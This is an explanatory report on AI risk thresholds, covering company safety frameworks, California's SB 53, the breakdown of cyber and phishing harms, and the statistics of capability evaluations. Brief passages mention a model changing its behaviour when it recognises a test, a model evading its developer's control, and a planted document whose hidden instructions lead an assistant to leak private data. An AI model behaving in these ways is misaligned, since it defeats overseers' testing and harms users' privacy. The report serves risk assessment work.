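# Measuring the uncertainty of AI risk thresholds and combining diverse evidence

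## What is an AI risk threshold, and why is it uncertain?

An AI risk threshold is the highest level of risk from an AI system that a company or government will accept, expressed as the likelihood and severity of some harm. Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and shipping have used such limits for decades. In AI the idea is recent and mostly concerns frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones. A developer about to release a model compares its estimate of the risk with the threshold, and adds safeguards or stops if the estimate is higher.

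Much of the current interest in thresholds dates from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how they chose them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union announced that they also intended to define thresholds (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations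 for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

The signatories could define a threshold by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards already in place, the deployment context or other factors, provided that it was possible to assess whether a model had breached it. That condition is hard to meet because people usually describe what they want to prevent as an outcome, such as mass deaths, which nobody can test a model for.

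### Outcomes, risks and capabilities

The word "risk" has more than one meaning. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that general management standards such as ISO 31000 define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. Safety standards such as ISO/IEC Guide 51 define it more narrowly as the probability and severity of harm to people. Work on AI thresholds mostly uses the narrower definition.

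Some thresholds put numbers on the severity of an outcome but not on its likelihood. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published its *Risk Management Framework*, which singles out requests that could help someone use weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism to kill more than a hundred people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The framework describes the likelihood only as "foreseeable and non-trivial".

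A risk threshold in the full sense specifies both the severity of a harm and a limit on its likelihood. The standard example comes from US aviation, where the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, sketch an equivalent for AI in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. They do not specify either amount.

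A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, without specifying a number of deaths or a probability. In March 2024, a group of Western and Chinese scientists, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, proposed that AI systems should not be able to replicate or upgrade themselves without people's explicit approval and help. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) classes this as a "red line", a limit on capability that applies whatever safeguards are in place. Developers' own capability thresholds more often trigger a requirement for more safeguards. For example, once a model can give a certain kind of help with a biological weapon, the developer has to add protections before continuing.

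Laws also refer to the computing power used to train a model. Computing power is a rough sign of capability, which is itself a rough sign of risk, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look.

### Why risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds

When Koessler and colleagues were writing in 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies with capability thresholds, but no company appeared to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. The researchers argue that capability thresholds leave out other factors that affect whether a dangerous ability leads to harm, including how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, whether they can get access to it and how well society has prepared. A company that asks only whether a capability could cause a catastrophe ignores how likely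 that is, so it may set its threshold too strictly. Thresholds for different fields, such as cyberattacks and persuasion, may also allow quite different levels of risk without anyone noticing.

Risk thresholds can use the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, in every field. They set the limit before the assessment, which makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. They also leave developers free to look for cheaper or better safeguards.

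The main argument against risk thresholds is that AI risk is hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to count, so estimates have to draw on modelling and expert judgement, which handle rare events badly, and the worst events are rare. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on malicious actors and society's weak points. A company that needs a low risk estimate to release a model also has an incentive to produce one. Koessler and colleagues accept these points, and note that a model's capabilities are much easier to evaluate than its risk.

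They therefore propose that a company or regulator first define a risk threshold, then build a risk model that traces the paths from a capability to harm. It uses the risk model to find the capability level at which the risk would cross the threshold without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on when making decisions about a particular AI model. As long as risk estimates remain unreliable, the risk threshold should inform these decisions but not determine them.

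If risk estimates are too weak to decide a release directly, they are also too weak to set a capability threshold precisely, because both decisions rely on the same risk model. The sequence still helps, because the estimate is made before a finished model is waiting for release and outsiders can examine the chain of reasoning.

### What companies and legislators have adopted

By late 2025, twelve developers had published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets thresholds and describes what follows when a model reaches them. Ten of the twelve developers listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* were among the original Seoul signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in AI and in older industries such as aviation and nuclear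 power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum probability and severity of harm that the company will accept, partly because the frameworks left words such as "severe" undefined. Companies may do more than their frameworks describe, but the first step in Koessler and colleagues' sequence is largely missing from the public record.

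California made frameworks compulsory in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

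The legislature thus chose the outcome and left companies to set the capability thresholds. They must describe how they judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Exceeding the definition does not make a model illegal. The companies' main duties are to publish a framework, comply with it, summarise risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

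The figure of 50 people is plainly a choice. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, set the threshold at more than 100, and in a later Assembly analysis it is 50. Other US bills on frontier AI set similar thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, while the European Union also counts disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. From January 2027, a California department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but this review does not have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

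Much about how the law operates is still undecided. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists early choices to be made, including which companies such policies should cover, how detailed the companies' frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. New York and Illinois have taken up similar frameworks.

xAI's policy shows how quickly a published figure can change. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), of December that year, replaced the hundred deaths with California's definition. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), of June, contains neither figure. The company now undertakes to estimate the probability and severity of harm and to apply a safety margin, in terms that follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but it gives no number for the risk it would accept.

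| Limit | Harm | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing | One in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear industry | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | No figure ("foreseeable and material") |
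| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damages | No figure ("foreseeable and non-trivial") |
| xAI, December 2025 | As in SB 53 | No figure |
| xAI, June 2026 | No figure | No figure |

Only the limits from aviation and nuclear power include a probability, which makes them easier to test than limits that give only a severity. If airlines fly 50 million hours in a year, a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours means 0.05 failures a year, or one every twenty years. Engineers can compare that with accident records and component tests. They cannot do the same for "more than 50 deaths", because it gives no probability, and almost any powerful technology has some chance of contributing to 50 deaths.

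At the 2025 Paris summit, experts from both industries met AI developers and officials to discuss the comparison. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, an account of the meeting, records the main objections: frontier models are new, they keep changing, few incidents have occurred, and a general-purpose system has no single use for which to count failures. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its thresholds were first discussed. The unit of time is also hard to choose. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies, but developing a biological weapon may take several years and would then fall outside that period.

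xAI did also publish limits that anyone with the right test can check. In both 2025 versions the company would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. Neither framework contains an argument that connects an answer rate of 1 in 20 with the chance of a hundred deaths. A reader cannot tell whether the limit is strict or lax.

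### Four sources of uncertainty

A developer may be unsure for several reasons whether its model exceeds a threshold such as California's, and these reasons call for different remedies.

It may be unclear where a threshold should be set, because that depends on value judgements about how much harm is worth accepting for what benefit, how much a company should spend on reducing it, and whether it is worse to stop a safe model or to release a dangerous one. Mature industries have not agreed on an answer. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit on transporting dangerous substances that treats a likelihood of 1 in 10,000 per year as unacceptable, and a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels that sets the unacceptable level at 1 in a billion per year. The two limits cover different activities, but the Swiss one is 100,000 times stricter.

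Expert opinion is clearer on how AI risk thresholds should be set and used than on how much risk they should allow. In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues put 98 statements to 166 experts and recorded their agreement on a scale from −2 to 2. The experts wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify (average score 1.56) and rejected the idea that AI companies alone should set them (−1.43). They thought risk thresholds should inform release decisions (1.22), and agreed about as strongly that reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking (1.23). Their average response was neutral (0.00) on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically bar a release. They modestly supported deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (0.56), though private-sector respondents were close to neutral. Schuett and colleagues designed the survey on the assumption that thresholds are worth having,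 and their results include no figure for a tolerable number of deaths or a tolerable probability.

The wording of a threshold is a separate source of uncertainty. Two people may agree on California's definition and still disagree about whether a model meets it, because one takes a "material" risk to mean 1 in 100 per year and the other 1 in 100,000. Deciding whether a model would "materially contribute" to a risk also requires a baseline, which is the risk that would exist without the model. Koessler and colleagues observe that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include AI systems already on the market, and that companies which count their competitors' models may each behave recklessly because the others do. SB 53 settles part of this. It excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model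 (a broadly trained, general-purpose model), so a developer cannot rely on a rival's chatbot giving the same answer.

The system's capabilities are also uncertain. A test samples a few tasks under artificial conditions, and xAI warns in its 2025 frameworks that a model may change its behaviour when it recognises a test. Finally, it is uncertain how those capabilities would lead to harm. That depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how many of them the model would help past the step where they would otherwise have failed, and what defences they would meet. For rare or unprecedented catastrophes, Raman and colleagues expect such estimates to give a very broad range of plausible values rather than a clear line.

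More evidence helps reduce the last two sources of uncertainty, but not the first, which someone has to decide. It helps with unclear wording only after someone defines the terms.

### Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty

Risk analysts distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is the variation that remains even when one knows the underlying probabilities. For example, a person who knows that a die is fair still cannot predict the next roll. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If a die is loaded and nobody knows how, players can learn about its bias by rolling it more. Similarly, a developer may not know whether its model raises the yearly chance of a successful attack by 1 in 1,000 or by 1 in 100,000. Trials and data on attempted attacks could narrow that range, but even knowing the exact chance would not reveal whether an attack will happen next year.

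Analysts express epistemic uncertainty with a probability distribution, which assigns a weight to each value that a quantity might have. An interval summarizes this distribution. A 90% interval from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 per year means that the person making the estimate thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value lies between those two numbers. The true value may still fall outside the interval, and an overconfident person will give intervals that are too narrow.

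The shape of the distribution can matter as much as its centre. Suppose the threshold for some catastrophe is a yearly probability of 1 in 5,000, and an estimator thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. The middle value is below the threshold, but the average, about 1 in 2,700, is above it because the highest value outweighs the other two. If the estimator reported only "1 in 10,000", the model would appear to pass.

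## How is an intolerable outcome broken down into measurable indicators?

Analysts work backwards from an outcome such as mass deaths to things they can measure. They begin with a risk scenario, a chain of events that leads from an AI capability to the harm. For each step, they list the conditions that would let it succeed, such as a skilled attacker or a weak defence. They then look for an indicator of each condition, such as a test score, an experimental result or a count of past incidents.

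Criminals might use AI in a ransomware attack on a group of hospitals, locking the computers and demanding payment. For patients to die as a result, the criminals have to get into the network, find the systems that matter, lock them and keep them locked for long enough. Tests of a model's hacking skill provide evidence about the first few steps. The last step depends largely on whether the hospitals have working backups, which tests of the model can't measure.

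Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express the structure as a formula. For each type of attack, the expected harm per year is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm that a successful attempt causes on average. P is itself a product, because the attacker has to complete every step: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, where each p is the probability of completing one step given that the earlier ones succeeded. Some steps have alternatives. An attacker can get into a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and if the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p_trick)(1 − p_flaw). With chances of 30% and 20%, that comes to 44%.

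An AI model could raise any of these quantities by attracting more attackers, helping each of them succeed more often, or making each success more damaging. A test of the model's skill is mostly evidence about P.

### Meta's path from outcome to capability

Among the developers, Meta follows this order most explicitly. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, from 2025, starts with catastrophic outcomes, describes threat scenarios that could produce them, and identifies the capabilities that would enable each scenario. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, reproduce its three cyber outcomes, the first of which works as follows:

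- **Outcome:** an automated break-in, from start to finish, to a large corporate network that follows the best security practices.
- **Threat scenario:** an AI system gets into the network, moves between machines and steals vital data or demands a ransom, quickly or for much less than criminals charge for such a service.
- **Enabling capability:** the model reliably completes complex capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which participants break into a purpose-built system to find a hidden piece of text, at the level of a professional.

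The capability is easy to test but far removed from any harm. Even the "outcome" is only a break-in, and Meta did not estimate how often a model that passes the challenges would achieve one, or how many break-ins would be catastrophic.

In April 2026 Meta replaced this document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which keeps the same order but changes much of the content. The first cyber outcome is now an attack, on a target with only the security typical of its kind, that causes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". The enabling capabilities include planning whole intrusions without setting off alarms, writing malware that evades common detection tools, and producing personalised scam messages on a massive scale. In 2025 a model reached a threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, but now it generally does so if it could "substantially contribute" to one,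 which is a lower bar.

Meta also explains that the outcomes it selects must have a causal pathway that testers can simulate, cause devastating harm on a large scale, be impossible today without general-purpose AI, and either take effect immediately or be impossible to remedy. These criteria make the framework easier to apply, but they exclude harms that build up gradually, which Meta handles through other processes. Meta does not publish the full list of steps in each scenario because it is still weighing transparency against security. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether every step has an indicator.

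### How developers word their cyber thresholds

Jackson and colleagues compared Meta's cyber thresholds with those of Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The same elements recur: the attacker's skill, new attack strategies, attacks on infrastructure, multi-stage operations, automation of the whole attack, and the discovery of zero-days (software flaws still unknown to the maker). Developers define these elements differently. For example, Amazon considers a person with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, while one of Magic's conditions concerns a malicious expert.

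Few of the thresholds contained numbers. Magic's threshold applied if its model made it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. Meta's second cyber scenario concerned flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a threshold at which the model more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks, but OpenAI later dropped it, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. These numbers measure effort rather than harm. If finding a certain kind of flaw costs $1 million today, a model would reach Magic's threshold by cutting that to $100,000, but someone would still have to estimate how many more attackers would pay that price and what they would do with the flaw.

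Jackson and colleagues criticise the wording of the thresholds on five grounds, some of which developers have since addressed. One criticism is that the thresholds focus too much on novel threats. A fully automated break-in to a fully patched network would be alarming but is unlikely, and a developer that watches only for this may overlook AI that makes ordinary attacks cheaper and more common. Meta's new version partly corrects this by lowering the target's defences to a typical level and including mass-produced scam messages. However, it still favours novel threats because it requires that an outcome be impossible without AI.

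Another complaint is that thresholds are yes-or-no cut-offs with no probabilities attached. This is still the usual form, even though developers often cannot give a clear yes or no. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the same of Astra, then an upcoming model, and the company's highest cyber threshold.

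Vague qualifiers also remain. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level if it automates either whole cyber operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws. An online commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called this definition vague and pointed out that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates anything. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, repeats both phrases and adds "substantial capability uplift". In that document, OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of cyber harm, but the published tiers contain no probabilities.

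There has been more progress on baselines. Jackson and colleagues objected that developers often compare a new model with earlier AI systems, which makes each model appear to add only a little risk while the total keeps growing. Meta now compares the cost and time of an attack with what would be feasible without frontier AI. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline stays fixed as AI improves, but its cyber tiers have no such date. Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind specified a comparison "without generative AI" for its cyber threshold, whereas OpenAI's 2025 framework specified none.

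The remaining flaw is that thresholds were often unclear about whether they applied to the model alone or to the model used by a skilled person with other software. OpenAI now names "small organizations" as the users in its middle cyber tier, and Meta has committed to testing a model with the tools it would have in use.

Differences in wording can lead companies to different conclusions about the same model. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on additional expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues note that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described dangerous cyber capabilities but left the exact threshold undecided, and version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the cyber category without setting one. The changelog in Anthropic's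 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions by July.

Some of this instability comes from the subject itself. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, reports an emerging consensus on the main cyber thresholds. It also warns that clear thresholds are inherently difficult to set, because defenders keep patching old flaws, new ones keep appearing, and the same skills help both attackers and defenders.

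### A worked case: phishing

Jackson and colleagues use phishing to show what a fuller decomposition would involve. Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to reveal passwords, transfer money or install malicious software. They start from a threshold that they acknowledge has some of the flaws they criticise. A model would cross it by changing attackers' methods so much that defenders could not keep up, or by causing "a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape".

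An intolerable outcome can be made measurable by narrowing its scope. Here the scope narrows from attackers' methods in general to social engineering, which exploits people rather than machines, and then to phishing. A scheme by Schmitt and Flechais divides AI's contribution into realistic content, personal targeting and automation, and the volume of attacks is added as a fourth variable. The proposed evidence for each variable covers both attack and defence.

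| Variable | Evidence about attack | Evidence about defence |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic content | Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks); attempts by testers to get past the model's refusals and filters | Tests of filters and of tools that detect AI-written content |
| Personal targeting | Benchmarks; intelligence on attackers' current methods | Loss of accuracy when filters face personalised messages; studies of staff training |
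| Automation | Tests of planning and tool use; black-market prices for malicious AI services | Time taken to contain an attack; how often defenders update their detection models |
| Volume and scope | Past counts of attacks; studies of how many more people AI would make capable of attacking | How often models refuse harmful requests; the cost of defences and the chance that organisations apply them properly |

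Jackson and colleagues drew their figures for these variables from very different kinds of evidence. For personal targeting, they cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues with an AI tool that researched its targets from public information and then contacted them. The tool achieved a click-through rate of 54%, about the same as human experts, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. The measured uplift is therefore 42 percentage points over traditional phishing and about zero over an expert. The AI's advantage over the expert is that it can write to far more people at little cost, which the click-through rate does not measure.

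Click rates also vary with the setting. In 2018, Seymour and Tully had reported rates of 30% to 66% using much simpler machine learning to pick targets on social media and write to them about their interests. Lohn and Jackson still did not anticipate the later result when they modelled AI's effect on phishing in 2022. In their model, AI matched human experts, at a click rate of 30%, only under the most optimistic assumptions about its capabilities.

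A click is still several steps away from a loss. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of messages get past the email filter, 54% of the people who receive them click, and 5% of clicks give the attacker a working login. The chance that any one message yields a login is then 0.27%. With a click rate of 12%, it is 0.06%. Both the click rate and the chance of a login fall by a factor of 4.5, but only because the example assumes that both kinds of message are equally likely to pass the filter, which would need its own test. An attacker who obtained a login would still have to use it to cause serious damage.

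The evidence on automation comes from a laboratory demonstration in which Begou and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model already modest by 2023 standards, to build fake websites for collecting passwords. The process took 29 seconds on average and worked in 31% of attempts. Jackson and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the small amount of text the model could process at once. GPT-5's limit is more than 24 times higher. The success rate comes from one task and one obsolete model, and probably understates what attackers can do now.

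Real-world counts are available for the volume of phishing attacks. The Anti-Phishing Working Group observed about 275,000 attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. This trend has no comparison group, and the counts do not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. The period also starts more than two years before the release of ChatGPT.

The FBI's figures come closest to measuring harm. In 2024 it received 193,407 complaints about phishing and related deception, with reported losses of just over $70 million, or roughly $360 per complaint. These figures include only what victims reported, and the average is almost no help in estimating the chance of a single attack that costs a billion dollars.

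Defences can change the outcome as much as attacks can. In the same research by Heiding and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages without flagging any legitimate ones. This result comes from a test set, and such a filter protects only the organisations that use it.

Jackson and colleagues propose linking these variables in a Bayesian network, a graph of conditional probabilities. Their illustrative version ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email, far short of the threshold they began with. They have not calculated the probability of crossing that threshold, and they note that no standard method yet exists for converting evaluation results into probabilities. The case replaces one vague sentence with a list of specific things to measure, but nobody has yet measured most of them together.

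### Which scenarios to model

A complete assessment needs many scenarios like this one, and the estimate excludes the risk from any that the analysts leave out. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) choose scenarios by combining an actor, a target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks, they use five levels of attacker from the research organisation RAND, ranging from hobbyists to the most capable states. The targets come from government lists of critical infrastructure, and the attack types come from an analysis of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. This produces 560 combinations.

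They then remove unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets, and favour attacks that have been common. The remaining set also has to cover the ways AI can help attackers: making them more skilled, letting them attack more often, and making new kinds of attack possible. Cyber experts check the choices.

The next decision is how finely to divide each scenario. Murray and colleagues split each step until an expert could estimate its probability, and leave out anything the attacker could do without. Small steps are easier to match with a particular test and show where a safeguard would help most. But splitting further can make the estimate worse. An expert who estimates how often states succeed in breaking into a network can draw on known results, whatever method the attackers used. If the model instead breaks this step down by method, it misses any method that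 is not listed. Experts may also imagine different circumstances for each small step, so that their combined answers describe an attack that could not happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting when there are data on the result of a step but not on how attackers achieved it.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the AI system instead of the attacker. It adapts a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, and covers four aspects of a system and its surroundings: its capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous fields, its "affordances" (such as internet access or connected tools), and the parts of society or nature that it could affect. Assessors imagine each aspect in turn at the highest level plausible for the system, hold everything else constant and ask what new harm becomes possible. They also look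 at pairs of aspects, since a model with detailed knowledge of cybersecurity may be much more dangerous once it has privileged access to a network. They consider harm from a system's failures as well as from its skills. For example, a system that is good at planning but poor at foreseeing side effects may competently carry out an unsafe plan.

For each hazard, the assessors trace a pathway with six elements. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that adds outside documents to its store of information. The pathway starts with a source aspect, the ability to take in documents, which creates an initial hazard: someone could plant a document containing hidden instructions. In an intermediate step, the assistant stores the document. The "propagation operator", the mechanism that carries the risk forward, acts when the assistant later retrieves the document and follows the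 instructions. In the final hazard, the assistant sends private data to an outsider, which harms the terminal aspect, people's privacy. Assessors can trace the pathway forwards from the capability or backwards from the harm, and doing both helps to reveal gaps.

The two methods have different weaknesses. Murray and colleagues rely partly on history, which makes their scenarios easier to quantify but favours attacks that resemble past ones, so they add some novel scenarios. They select scenarios by actor, target and attack type, which suits deliberate misuse better than accidents, which have no attacker. They do not claim that their methodology works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their survey can pick up accidents and slow social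 effects, but it yields only coarse bands of likelihood and severity. Murray and colleagues describe choosing scenarios this way as systematic but potentially overwhelming.

For a threshold stated in deaths or dollars, the narrower method comes closer to producing a number comparable with the threshold. That number covers only the scenarios in the model, so a broad survey is still useful beforehand to find what the detailed models would miss.

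### Choosing indicators

Each step then needs an indicator. Murray and colleagues consider four kinds. Uplift studies compare how well people perform a task with and without AI, and in red-teaming, experts try to make a model behave harmfully. Both are informative, but they are expensive and apply only to the model tested, so they soon go out of date. Incident reports describe real harm, but those involving AI are still scarce and may not apply to newer models. Benchmarks are cheap and can be run on any model, so Murray and colleagues rely on them for now.

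They require three things of a benchmark. Its tasks must resemble the step in the scenario, and independent experts must verify that they do. Researchers in the field must accept it as a sound measure. And the best models must still score well below the maximum, because a test that every model passes cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a safer one.

This last requirement is hard to meet for long. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. Meta's 2025 framework used the same type of exercise as its indicator of a dangerous capability.

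Murray and colleagues avoid benchmarks in which another AI system grades the answers, because changing the grader would make old and new scores incomparable. They prefer a few substantial, realistic tasks to many multiple-choice questions. They also want tasks that can be ranked by difficulty, so that experts can consider what a model could do if it solved every task up to a given level. Jackson and colleagues would also like cyber tests to cover every stage of an attack and to be open to outside inspection.

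Tests that follow a whole scenario come closer to these aims. Anterola and colleagues use one by Folkerts and colleagues, in which AI agents attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. They consider it the best public evidence of its kind, but they don't treat it as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

### What is lost when a proxy stands in for an outcome

Even a good indicator measures something other than the harm itself. Benchmarks usually match the risk scenario only partly, and Murray and colleagues choose the one with the most relevant tasks for each step. Wisakanto and colleagues add that benchmarks show what a model can do but are poor at showing whether it would use an ability to pursue a goal. This matters when the feared harm comes from the model itself rather than from a criminal.

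High and low scores also differ in strength as evidence. OpenAI treats the capability it observes in a single round of testing as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model. It also says that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that a high score does not prove the model has reached the threshold. These positions are in some tension, because a low score that is only a lower bound cannot rule out much unless the testers tried hard to get a high one.

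An indicator can seem sensible but measure the wrong thing. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, Anthropic, 2026) compared real attacks that used AI with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Its findings cast doubt on the assumption that attackers' technical sophistication or range of techniques indicates how dangerous they are. Several developers' thresholds depend on this kind of sophistication.

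Measures of harm can also be proxies. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That figure includes what organisations spend on defence, whereas California's SB 53 counts only deaths, serious injuries and property damage from a single incident. A model could add billions of dollars to the yearly total through small frauds without causing an incident that meets SB 53's definition, or cause one such incident and barely change the total.

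For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues used the same structure of attempts, probabilities and harm, but concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any numerical threshold. The decomposition instead showed which measurements were missing.

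## How uncertain is the result of a capability evaluation?

A capability evaluation gives an AI model a set of tasks and counts how many it completes. The score is an estimate of the model's ability. It may be off because the testers used too few tasks, and a larger test would reduce that error. It may also be off because the test measures the wrong thing or the testers did not get the model to perform as well as it can. A larger test would make the score more precise but would not correct these errors.

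### The margin of error on a score

Suppose a developer sets a capability threshold at a 50% success rate on one type of hacking task, and a new model completes 24 out of 40, or 60%. A different 40 tasks of the same type would probably have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggested treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set. The developer wants to know the model's success rate on the whole set.

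The standard error measures how far a sample's score typically lies from that true rate. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of tasks. In the example it comes to 7.7 percentage points. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, recommended reporting it next to every score, because developers mostly compared headline numbers without error bars. His method relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors then gives a 95% confidence interval, here about 45% to 75%. Since n is under a square root, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many tasks.

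Confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem are reliable only when there are many results, and tests of dangerous capabilities often have few. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small tests of models whose true success rates they knew, then checked how often the intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

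The method fails most obviously when a score is close to 0% or 100%. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the testers had proved that the model could never succeed. If it passes 19 of the 20, the interval extends to 105%. Safety testers often see such scores, because they test for dangerous behavior that they hope a model will almost never show.

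Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval contains every true rate under which the observed score would not be surprising. Its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the model that failed all 20 tasks, the interval runs from 0% to 16%, which is much more sensible. For 24 successes in 40 tasks it runs from about 45% to 74%, almost the same as before, so the choice of method matters little when a score is near the middle.

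The other alternative is Bayesian. The tester starts with a prior, a distribution describing their beliefs about the success rate before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every rate as equally likely, then after S successes in N tasks the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S). In the example this is Beta(25, 17), and 89% of it lies above the threshold of one half, so the developer can say that the true rate exceeds the threshold with a probability of about 0.89. The Wilson interval does not support such a statement, because its 95% refers to how often intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate over many repeated tests. The developer must still decide whether 0.89 is high enough to treat the threshold as crossed.

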